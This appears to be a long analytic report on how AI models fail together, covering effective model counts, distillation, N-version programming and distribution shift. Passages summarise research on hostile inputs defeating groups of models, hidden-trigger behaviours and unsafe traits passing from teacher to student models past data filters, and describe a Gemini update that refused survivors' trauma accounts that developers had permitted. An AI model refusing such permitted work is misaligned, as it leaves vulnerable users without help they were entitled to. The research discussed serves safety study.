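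The larger fall in group robustness doesn't prove that the models share weaknesses, because the number of inputs needed to defeat a group can fall steeply even if its models have nothing in common. Suppose each hostile input has a 10% chance of defeating each model, independently of the other inputs and models. It then takes about 18 inputs to defeat 85% of a large group. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 15%, the number falls by a third, to about 12, only because each model has become somewhat easier to defeat.

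The original members of the group of six were base models with no safety training, and DeepSeek-R1's outputs would have taught them to reason and answer questions as well as passing on any flaws. The second teacher's effect is also uncertain in both groups, because its outputs always came after the first teacher's. The large fall in the group of six could be due to Claude Opus 4.6, the additional training, or the combination.

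Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide little evidence about an epidemic, because a hostile input comes from a deliberate search for a weakness, and a new disease isn't designed to fool anybody.

### What students inherit from a teacher

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, isolated the teacher's effect. They made two versions of one model, Qwen3-32B, to serve as teachers. One was more willing to risk harm to people to achieve a goal, and the other was more likely to avoid that risk. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, which had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both had answered correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's answers. Because the questions and the training procedure were the same, any consistent difference between the students had to come from the teacher.

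They tested the students on scenarios in which a model has to choose between its goal and people's safety.

| | Teacher that avoids harm | Teacher that accepts harm |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher avoids harm | 56% | 25% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoids harm | 59% | 31% |
| Student based on Granite-4.1-8B avoids harm | 52% | 28% |

Although Granite is IBM's model and Qwen is Alibaba's, training with the same teacher model shifted both in the same direction, by almost as much as the teachers differed from each other. If a hospital had bought one product based on each, both products would have handled risk in the same way despite coming from different suppliers.

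Much of the effect came from about 2% of positions in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words or parts of words. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between students shrank by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for the Granite student. The words at those positions were often quite ordinary, so a person reading the answers would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

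Filtering the training data may not solve the problem either. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined what unsafe teachers passed on to students after a filter had removed suspicious behaviour from the examples. The remaining actions were, if anything, milder than those in the comparison data, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious. Using more data could make the problem worse. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes traits that become easier to detect in students as the number of examples grows.

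But distillation doesn't copy everything. When Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well and still make predictions that differ substantially from its teacher's.

The type of flaw also seems to matter. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that refused to answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the input. The teachers did this almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of the behaviour. Students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities, rather than only the words it chose, could inherit considerably more. Broader properties of a teacher, such as benchmark performance, passed to students much more easily.

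This distinction could matter when conditions change suddenly. If a teacher model misjudges one unusual combination of symptoms that never appears in the outputs used to train its students, the students might not inherit the mistake. If they came from different base models, some might judge patients with those symptoms correctly. Students are more likely to inherit a teacher's general tendency to play down unfamiliar symptoms. None of these experiments tested either kind of failure in medicine, so this is only a guess about which flaws would spread.

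### One update, many applications

Flaws can take months to spread through training, but in a day a provider can change every application that uses its hosted model. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Kilpatrick (2025), a product manager at Google, explained in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that requests for the March version would now go to the new one. Developers got the improved model without doing anything, but those who had requested the March version by name and tested their software with it were now using a different version.

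Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes how a model update disrupted software that helped survivors of sexual violence turn their experiences into reports for legal purposes. After the update, the model refused to process such material, even though the software's Australian developer, Jack Darcy, had used Google's own settings to allow it. Therapists, social workers and government agencies used the software, and some of them got stuck in the middle of interviews with clients. The update was meant to improve the model and probably did help many applications. Google reported better coding and fewer errors when the model used outside tools.

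Other developers had similar trouble, and some complained that their instructions and tests were no longer reliable because Google had replaced the underlying model. One contributor to *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, conceded that the company's policy on preview versions technically allowed the change. According to Techzine, Google confirmed that it knew about the report but didn't explain the cause.

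These are developers' own accounts, and nobody seems to have counted how many applications broke. This also wasn't a distribution shift, because the survivors' stories hadn't changed. But the effect on users was much the same, because a tool that had worked on Monday failed later that week and they had no time to find a replacement.

It also shows how little protection a choice of applications can offer. Darcy's software for trauma survivors failed, and so did InnerPiece, a different developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, which began telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process. A support service that kept one of these products as a backup for the other would have lost both in the same week.

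## Population size: how many independent models are there?

The two trauma-support apps ran on one company's model, so counting them as separate chances of survival would have been a mistake. The rescue formula magnifies such mistakes because N₀, the population size when conditions change, multiplies both sources of helpful mutants.

For AI, "population size" can mean the number of copies in use, the number of distinct models, or the number of independent failure patterns. Suppose 1,000 clinics run triage software from five vendors, four of which built their products on the same foundation model. The clinics have 1,000 copies and five products, but only two failure patterns if the foundation model determines how a product handles an unfamiliar disease.

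### Copies add capacity

A million copies of a model can assess a million patients at once, which is valuable during an epidemic. But the copies add no variation because a computer copies model weights exactly, whereas bacteria make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, which produces new variants.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question, but this makes them only slightly more independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten ratings of the same item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For one very consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

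### The effective number of models

Distinct models usually fall somewhere between exact copies and full independence, and the effective number of models measures where. Suppose each of k models fails on a share p of cases, and the failures of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The share of models that fail varies from case to case, and its variance is

Var = p(1 − p) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this by adding up k variances of p(1 − p) and k(k − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), then dividing by k². With independent models, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. The number of independent models that would give the same variance as the actual group is therefore

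k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Number of models | k_eff if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When the correlation ρ between models is positive, the effective number of independent models can't exceed 1/ρ, however many models there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are equivalent to about two independent ones.

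Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people was treated as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6, and groups of five were worth almost 2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

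Some of those items were hard, so Kohli simulated independent models with separate error rates for items on which the 100 people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. The simulated panel's majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap. But when 100 people are almost evenly split, siding with the minority isn't clearly a mistake, so the effective number might be higher on tasks with clearer answers.

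The estimated number of independent models also depends on whether researchers measure the correlation between errors or between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provided the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. But this estimate is based on how much the models' answers varied together, so it counts agreement on correct answers as dependence. Five perfect models would always agree, so they would count as exactly one independent evaluation even though they had no failures to share.

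### Five models with a common cause of failure

The effective number describes how much the average error varies. It does not give the probability that every model fails, which may matter most to a region with five hospitals.

Suppose five models each fail in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all five fail in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that half of each model's failures have a common cause, such as a textbook error that all five learned. In 5% of cases, the common cause makes every model fail. In the other 95%, each model fails independently about 5.3% of the time, so its total failure rate is still 10%. All five now fail together in about 5% of cases, 5,000 times as often as before. Adding more models that share the common cause makes practically no difference to this rate.

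A common cause needn't be all-or-nothing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents correlated errors by giving each model j a hidden score:

Z_j = √c · U + √(1 − c) · ξ_j

All the models share the factor U, which could represent how ordinary or strange a case is. The factor ξ_j is specific to one model, and c sets the balance between U and ξ_j. Both factors follow a standard bell curve, and a model fails when its score falls below a threshold. A strange case makes every model more likely to fail but never certain to, so an additional model always has some chance of being right.

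The table shows how often all the models fail together under each assumption. Each model fails in 10% of cases throughout. Setting c to 0.765 makes the correlation between any two models' errors 0.47 in both of the last two columns.

| Number of models | Independent failures | Shared factor that varies by degree | All-or-nothing common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
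| 20 | Almost never | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| 100 | Almost never | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Five models have an effective number of about 1.7 in both of those columns, but joint failure is twice as common in one as in the other. Treating the group as 1.7 independent models underestimates joint failure in both cases, since it gives a probability of 0.1^1.7, or about 2%.

For groups with distinct clusters, the effective number instead overstates the risk that everything fails at once. If three hospitals share one model and two share another that fails independently, the effective number is 1.9, only slightly higher, but all five fail in just 1% of cases. Hossain and colleagues distinguish failures that affect a whole group of models from failures in a vulnerable subgroup, because an average correlation can hide the difference. A regulator who wants to know how often everything fails at once has to count those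 events directly.

### The same average, a narrower spread

In the first triage example, diversity changed only how the failures clustered, not the expected number of failing hospitals. In the table below, the hospitals' models also share a common cause of failure, and each model has a 10% chance of failing when the new disease arrives.

| | One shared model | Five models, common cause | Five independent models |
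|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failing hospitals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 10% | 28% | 41% |
| Chance that all five fail | 10% | 5% | 0.001% |
| Expected harm if harm is the square of the number failing | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

If each hospital failure does the same amount of harm, the three arrangements are equally harmful on average. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures, because a hospital in difficulty can't send ambulances to its neighbours if they are failing too. If two simultaneous failures do four times as much harm as one, and five do 25 times as much, independent models reduce the expected harm by 72% and models with a common cause reduce it by 38% (last row).

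Diversity can also be a disadvantage. If a single undetected carrier is enough to start an outbreak, the risk depends on the chance that at least one hospital fails, which is four times as high with five independent models as with one shared model.

A second model also lets people reduce the average error rate. Suppose each hospital runs two models on every patient and asks a doctor to decide whenever they disagree. If the doctor is always right, the remaining errors are the cases that both models get wrong.

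| Second model | Cases that go to the doctor | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0% | 10% |
| Different model with a common cause | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Independent model | 18% | 1% |

Even a partly independent model nearly halves the errors, but the doctor has to review almost one patient in ten, which may be difficult during an epidemic.

### Programs that people wrote independently

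Software engineers tried this kind of protection long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting procedure picks the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures.

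Multi-version programming promised reliability on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every version on a million simulated cases.

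Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

Advocates of the method blamed the students' development process. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA study of 20 programs, which used a method closer to the one the critics favoured, reached the same conclusion. It also points out that Knight and Leveson had rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had not claimed that voting is useless. Single versions in their experiment failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and groups of three that voted failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often. But independent programs with the same average would have failed at a rate of roughly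 0.0000015.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

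The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This pattern of failures comes close to the all-or-nothing common cause, because most groups of three programs never failed, but those that did failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419.

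Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was therefore good at overruling one program with unusual faults, but much less effective at correcting the mistake that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a broader set of 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking a model to write the program in a different style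 made almost no difference.

Stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence that better models make more similar mistakes. The measure may explain part of this. It is the number of standard deviations by which the overlap between two programs' failures exceeds the overlap expected by chance. If two programs fail the same five tests out of ten, they score 3. If one program fails five tests and a better one fails just one of those five, they score 1, even though the better program passes every test that the other passes.

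Programs also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. The average score rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on extreme ones, but part of that rise came from having about twice as many extreme tests per problem, since more tests produce higher scores. Converting the scores to correlations gives a much smaller increase, from roughly 0.68 to 0.77.

### Several models from one dataset

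Writing or training each model separately is expensive, and hospitals may have only one good set of patient records among them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can use a single dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

The answer depends on why a model fails. Chance affects training through which people end up in the dataset and through random choices in the training procedure, such as the starting weights. For example, a newly trained model might have a 10% chance of misjudging a certain patient.

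- If the dataset is responsible, 10% of the datasets that developers might have collected lead to the error, whatever random choices follow. Training five models on one dataset leaves a 10% chance that all five are wrong.
- If the random choices are responsible, each training run has its own 10% chance of going wrong on any dataset. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated training helps when the training method is consistent across datasets. Let q be the chance that one run misjudges the patient, and let η be the chance that two runs with the same random choices but different datasets disagree about the patient. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √η of datasets,

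chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √η)^k

Consistency across datasets can produce diversity. If changing the dataset rarely changes the judgement, most errors must come from the random choices, which are made anew in every run.

The guarantee is hard to achieve in practice. With q at 0.1 and η at 0.01, the chance that five models all fail is at most 0.24% for 90% of datasets, but the other 10% could keep the overall risk at its original level. With η at 0.0001, the limit is 0.04% for 99% of datasets. But methods this consistent need enormous amounts of data, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers who want only a few models to train each one on a separate sample instead.

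Repeated training cannot supply information missing from the training data. If one patient in 1,000 belongs to a subgroup with unusual symptoms, a random sample of n patients contains nobody from it with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Patients in the sample | Chance that it misses the subgroup |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

If the sample misses the subgroup, all the models may misjudge its members, whether there are five models or five hundred. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires multiplying the data used in ordinary training by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). In the example, each tenfold reduction in risk requires only about 2,300 more patients.

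Separate datasets don't always beat a shared one. If five hospitals each train a model on their own 1,000 patients, there is a 0.7% chance that all five samples miss the subgroup. The chance is the same if they pool the records and train one model on all 5,000. But with separate samples, on average 37% of the hospitals have no examples of the subgroup, while pooling would usually give all five a model trained on at least one. This assumes that one example is enough to learn from, which is optimistic. If a model needs more, small separate samples do even worse.

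Splitting the data can still reduce joint failure when the cause is something other than a missing subgroup. Cohen and colleagues cite a result for tasks that some available model could solve perfectly. If two models are trained on separate halves of a dataset, the guaranteed limit on their joint error is lower, by a logarithmic factor, than the worst-case error of one model trained on all of it.

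A shared foundation model adds another source of joint failure. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to products that misjudge the patient 19% of the time, and the other half lead to products that do so 1% of the time, for an average of 10%. If five products use five separately trained foundation models, they all fail together once in 100,000 cases. If they share one, they all fail together about 12 times as often, even if all later development is independent.

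This extra data doesn't help with a disease that doesn't exist yet, because no past dataset, however large, contains a case of it.

### When a larger population does worse

Larger populations also have an advantage when conditions worsen gradually. *Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) models microbes in such an environment and shows that the chance of rescue rises along an S-shaped curve as population size or mutation rate increases.

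Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, found an exception that arises when the gene variant a population will need after the change is slightly harmful before it. Chance can make such a variant common or even universal in a small population, but natural selection removes it more reliably in a larger one. In a very large population, mutation produces so many new copies that some are almost certain to be available. The risk of extinction can therefore be highest at an intermediate size.

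Selection starts to dominate at a population size of roughly 1/s_d, where s_d is the variant's fitness disadvantage before the change. Mutation makes survival nearly certain at roughly 1/μ, where μ is the mutation rate. In Tanaka and Wahl's main example, s_d is 0.001 and μ is 0.00001, so the two turning points are about 1,000 and 100,000 individuals. Tanaka and Wahl suggest that several small populations might survive a sudden change better than one large one, because the variant may have become common in some of the small ones.

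Evolutionary rescue in the strict sense requires the variant to start out rare, so this result isn't an exception to it. When Tanaka and Wahl leave out populations in which every member already carries the variant, survival rises with size as usual. Their calculation also assumes that populations have had a long time to settle, on the order of 100,000 generations in the main example. Real small populations face other dangers in the meantime, including the build-up of harmful mutations.

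Competition on common benchmarks could have a similar effect on AI models. A triage model that refers patients with unfamiliar symptoms to a doctor would be valuable in an epidemic, but its caution might lower its score by half a percentage point on a benchmark of familiar diseases. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and models score about 90%, chance alone moves a score by about one point, so developers might keep the cautious model by luck. With 100,000 questions, chance moves the score by only about 0.1 points, so developers who chose the top scorer would nearly always discard the cautious model. If all developers did this with the same benchmark, the cautious model would disappear from the market.

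Nobody appears to have tested this directly. In the simulated markets described earlier, selection reduced the number of surviving lineages. This shows only that competition can remove variety, and the agents that disappeared might not have helped after a shift.

Common tests also have an advantage, because a common benchmark can remove shared weaknesses from every model if it contains questions that expose them. Knight and Leveson gave each program in their experiment its own set of 200 acceptance tests because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. However, in their reply to critics, they cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

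Unlike natural populations, AI developers can also keep a low-scoring model on purpose. Hospitals could encourage this by testing candidate models on their own patients and on deliberately strange cases. Five hospitals that did so might end up with five different models, much as isolated populations keep different variants. If all five instead bought the top model on the same leaderboard, they would probably end up with the same one.

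## Errors on shifted data: does diversity survive the shift?

Five hospitals that each test models on their own patients may choose five different models, but they will have compared them only on familiar diseases. The region's protection depends on how the models differ on the first patients with a new disease. A sudden change in the inputs could make the models' failures more or less alike, and there are good reasons to expect either.

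### Why a shift could push failures in either direction

Failures become more alike if the shift exposes a weakness that the models already shared. Suppose five triage models all misjudge patients with a rare set of symptoms because their training records contained no such patients. If these patients make up one in 1,000 arrivals, the weakness causes joint failures in 0.1% of cases and nobody notices. If an epidemic makes them half of all arrivals, the rate rises to 50%, even though the models haven't changed. These patients are an example of the missing subgroup that Cohen and colleagues worry about.

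Models' failures become less alike after a shift if the models agreed on familiar inputs for different reasons. One model might recognise pneumonia mainly from fast breathing and another mainly from low oxygen. Most pneumonia patients have both signs, so the models nearly always agree. If a new disease lowers oxygen without speeding up breathing, only the first model misses it.

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) shows how easily such hidden differences arise. The method takes one trained network, randomly disturbs one of its layers, and adjusts the next layer so that the output on a set of familiar examples hardly changes. Repeating this produces many networks that agree on familiar data but can disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement can indicate that an image is unlike the training data, but it doesn't mean that any of the networks is right about the image.

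The measure of similarity also matters, because models can fail together more often after a shift without becoming more alike. If two models each fail on 10% of familiar cases and 30% of new ones, and their failures are independent, they fail together on 1% of cases before the shift and 9% after it. For a hospital with a spare model, a more useful measure is how often the spare is right when the main model is wrong. With independent failures, that falls from 90% to 70%. A larger fall would mean that the shift had made the models more alike.

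### Language models on altered questions

Recent tests of language models offer more examples of shared weaknesses than of useful differences. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a test of 11 language models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered puzzles, largely because they repeated the memorized solution. In an invented example, a model might give the usual seven-trip solution for ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, even though the altered puzzle says that the boat holds all of them. The original solutions are widely available online, so models from different companies are likely to have memorized the same ones.

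The kind of change matters too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed 100 grade-school maths problems in seven ways to make 4,473 tests, then ran the tests on four models of very different strength. The models handled superficial changes such as new wording well. All four were fragile when the instructions conflicted or the problem had no answer.

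Neither result shows that the models failed on the same items. A medical experiment comes closer to measuring joint failure before and after a change. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 radiology questions under six conditions. In one condition, the models saw only the question and the possible answers. In another, they also saw passages from Radiopaedia, an online reference work, and every model got the same passages for a given question.

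The passages raised the models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0%. Wind and colleagues also formed four groups of three models and counted how often all three members chose the same wrong answer. This happened on 5.9% of questions without the passages and 6.5% with them. The difference is only about one question in 200, so it could easily be chance. But the passages did not reduce these joint failures, perhaps because all three models received the same passages, and a misleading one could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

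On each of the 15 questions that produced the most dangerous mistakes, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models (53% to 97%) chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient.

This experiment changed the information supplied with the questions but not the questions themselves. It is therefore more like a hospital connecting its model to a new reference library than like the arrival of a new disease.

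*The Oracle's Fingerprint* roughly compares three models' errors on familiar and unfamiliar forecasting questions. The models' training data may have included answers to some of the questions. On the 414 questions without signs of such leaks, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.78, almost the same as for the full set, so their mistakes were no more varied when they could not remember the answers.

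Specialised subjects test models on material that is probably scarce in their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, including more than four fifths of those the best model got wrong.

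That apparent buffering is partly an effect of having many models. If 14 models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be correct 98% of the time. A lawyer would also have no way of knowing which model to believe.

Tieman and Markou's results are more hopeful. Models that arranged text differently tended to share fewer failures, and this correlation was strongest on two collections of very hard questions, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340). This suggests that differences between models may matter more on hard material. But hard questions aren't necessarily unfamiliar, and neither test involved a sudden change.

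Models that interpret both images and text have similar problems on ordinary benchmarks. Bugaud (2026) estimates in *Hidden Clones* that 17 such models from eight families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right.

### When the better model stays better

Researchers have studied shifts for much longer with image classifiers, which need little enough compute that hundreds can be trained. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data, such as foggy pictures or satellite images from later years.

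On many shifts, one accuracy predicted the other almost perfectly. The relation is a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and a and b depend on the shift. Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², which is 1 when all the models lie exactly on the line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

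For pictures with artificial snow, a later study estimated a at 0.762 and b at −0.289. By this formula, a model with 95% accuracy on clear pictures would have 83% accuracy on snowy ones, and a model with 90% would have 75%, so the gap between them would grow from 5 points to 8.

This counts against keeping a weaker but unusual model in reserve for a shift, because if the line holds, that model will still be weaker afterwards. But the line describes only how many mistakes a model makes, not which ones.

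Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, argue that the accuracies fall on a line because the models are similar. They assume that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, which earlier experiments had confirmed, and prove that the accuracies must then follow a line unless the shift is large.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data doesn't hold for some shifts, and these are the most interesting cases for diversity. In one, models have to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so Miller and colleagues tested the models on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance,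 to 95% on the new one. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

Suppose five hospitals each buy a different model from this group, all with 95% accuracy on past data. After a change in staining, some of the models might work almost as well as before while others become useless. Nobody could have picked the good ones from their earlier scores. If all five hospitals had bought the same model, they would all have depended on how that one model handled the change.

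Miller and colleagues use a simplified model that helps explain why the line holds in some cases and breaks in others. It represents two classes of input as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A random shift there is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a given model relies on, so it hurts all the models in much the same way. The argument fails if the shift is related to what the models have learned, as when somebody designs hostile inputs. A new disease could also break the line if it alters signs that some triage models use and others ignore.

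The line can even slope downward, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data and irrelevant features can together cause this. In that case, if all five hospitals bought the model at the top of the leaderboard, they would all have a model that does badly on shifted data.

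### Agreement before and after

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, right or wrong, using hundreds of networks and more than 20 shifts. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and height. On the breast-tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

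Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on clear pictures and give the same answer on 90% of them. The first two rows below come from putting these figures into Baek and colleagues' lines for artificial snow. The other rows follow by arithmetic, since two networks agree only when both are right or both make the same mistake.

| | Clear pictures | Snowy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each network | 90% | 75% |
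| Same answer from both | 90% | 76% |
| Both wrong | At least 5% | At least 13% |
| Both wrong if failures were independent | 1% | 6% |
| Second network right when the first is wrong | At most 50% | At most 48% |

Joint failures become much more common after the shift, mainly because each network fails more often. The upper limit on the second network's usefulness as a backup hardly changes. So in this example, diversity could survive the shift at about its original level, which was not very high.

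Agreement between models is useful in practice because a hospital can measure it without knowing the right answers. If two models that normally agree on 90% of patients suddenly agree on 76%, something has probably gone wrong, and the drop would help the hospital notice a failure it would otherwise miss.

But this warning can fail when both models come from the same foundation model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports experiments with lightly fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP and the language models GPT-2 and OPT. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples kept agreeing on shifted data almost as much as on familiar data, even as their accuracy fell.

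By the same arithmetic, if each model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% but they still agree on 90% of cases, they must be wrong together on at least 20% of cases. When the first is wrong, the second is right at most 20% of the time, down from a possible 50% before the shift. The steady agreement would also reassure anyone monitoring it.

Agreement fell along with accuracy when each version started with different random weights in its final layer. With CLIP on corrupted pictures, accuracy estimates based on agreement were then off by an average of 15%, compared with 37% when only the order of the examples varied. On language tasks, agreement also fell with accuracy among models built on different foundation models. Five hospitals would therefore probably keep more of their diversity through a shift if their products were built on different foundation models. But the language models in these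 experiments are small and old, and nobody seems to have repeated the work with current ones.

### Networks that fail on the same strange pictures

Agreement counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) examined whether models fail on the same inputs, using error consistency, the measure k that later researchers adapted for language models. They tested 16 image networks on ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered picture: outlines, silhouettes, and objects with the wrong surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

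People correctly identified the shape of the wrongly textured objects 62% to 86% of the time. The networks did so only 12% to 27% of the time, because they all relied mainly on texture. They had all trained on the same large collection of photographs, in which texture is usually a good clue to what an object is, but for these objects it was misleading.

The networks' failures overlapped more than people's did on all three kinds of altered picture. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, had an error consistency of 0.71 with ResNet-50, a standard network. Each classified about 18% of the wrongly textured pictures correctly. If their failures had been independent, CORnet-S would also have been right on about 18% of the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the published figures imply that it was right on about 5%.

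Different training data reduced the overlap in errors more than different architecture did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compares ResNet-50 with a version of it trained on pictures with altered textures. These two generally shared fewer errors than two networks with different architectures, both trained on ordinary photographs. For hospitals, this suggests asking suppliers where their training data came from before asking how their models work.

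Geirhos and colleagues ran the closest earlier experiment to the one needed here, but it doesn't quite show how the shift affected diversity. The networks got about 96% of the ordinary photographs right, which left few errors to compare, and accuracy fell so far on the altered ones that most failures were bound to coincide. Error consistency corrects for that overlap, but a model that is right 5% of the time would still be no use to a hospital as a backup.

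### Combining models under a shift

Even partly different models might do better as an ensemble, which combines their outputs into one answer. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several ways of estimating how confident a network should be, using pictures corrupted to varying degrees. All the methods got worse as corruption increased. Ensembles of separately trained networks held up best on most measures, and about five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

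Later results are broadly consistent. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites similar findings for corrupted images and for financial losses on loans, where recent data differed from the historical training data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that, under a shift, the stated confidence of random groups of three models matched their accuracy better than a single model's did. This was also true of models fine-tuned from foundation models. For satellite images under cloud, however, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that ensembles helped only partly.

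An ensemble also uses more computing power than any one of its members, so its advantage may have nothing to do with diversity. Abe and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles with single, larger networks. When a larger network matched an ensemble on ordinary data, it did about as well on shifted data too. If that holds generally, a hospital could get the same protection from one better model, at least against the kinds of shift that researchers usually test.

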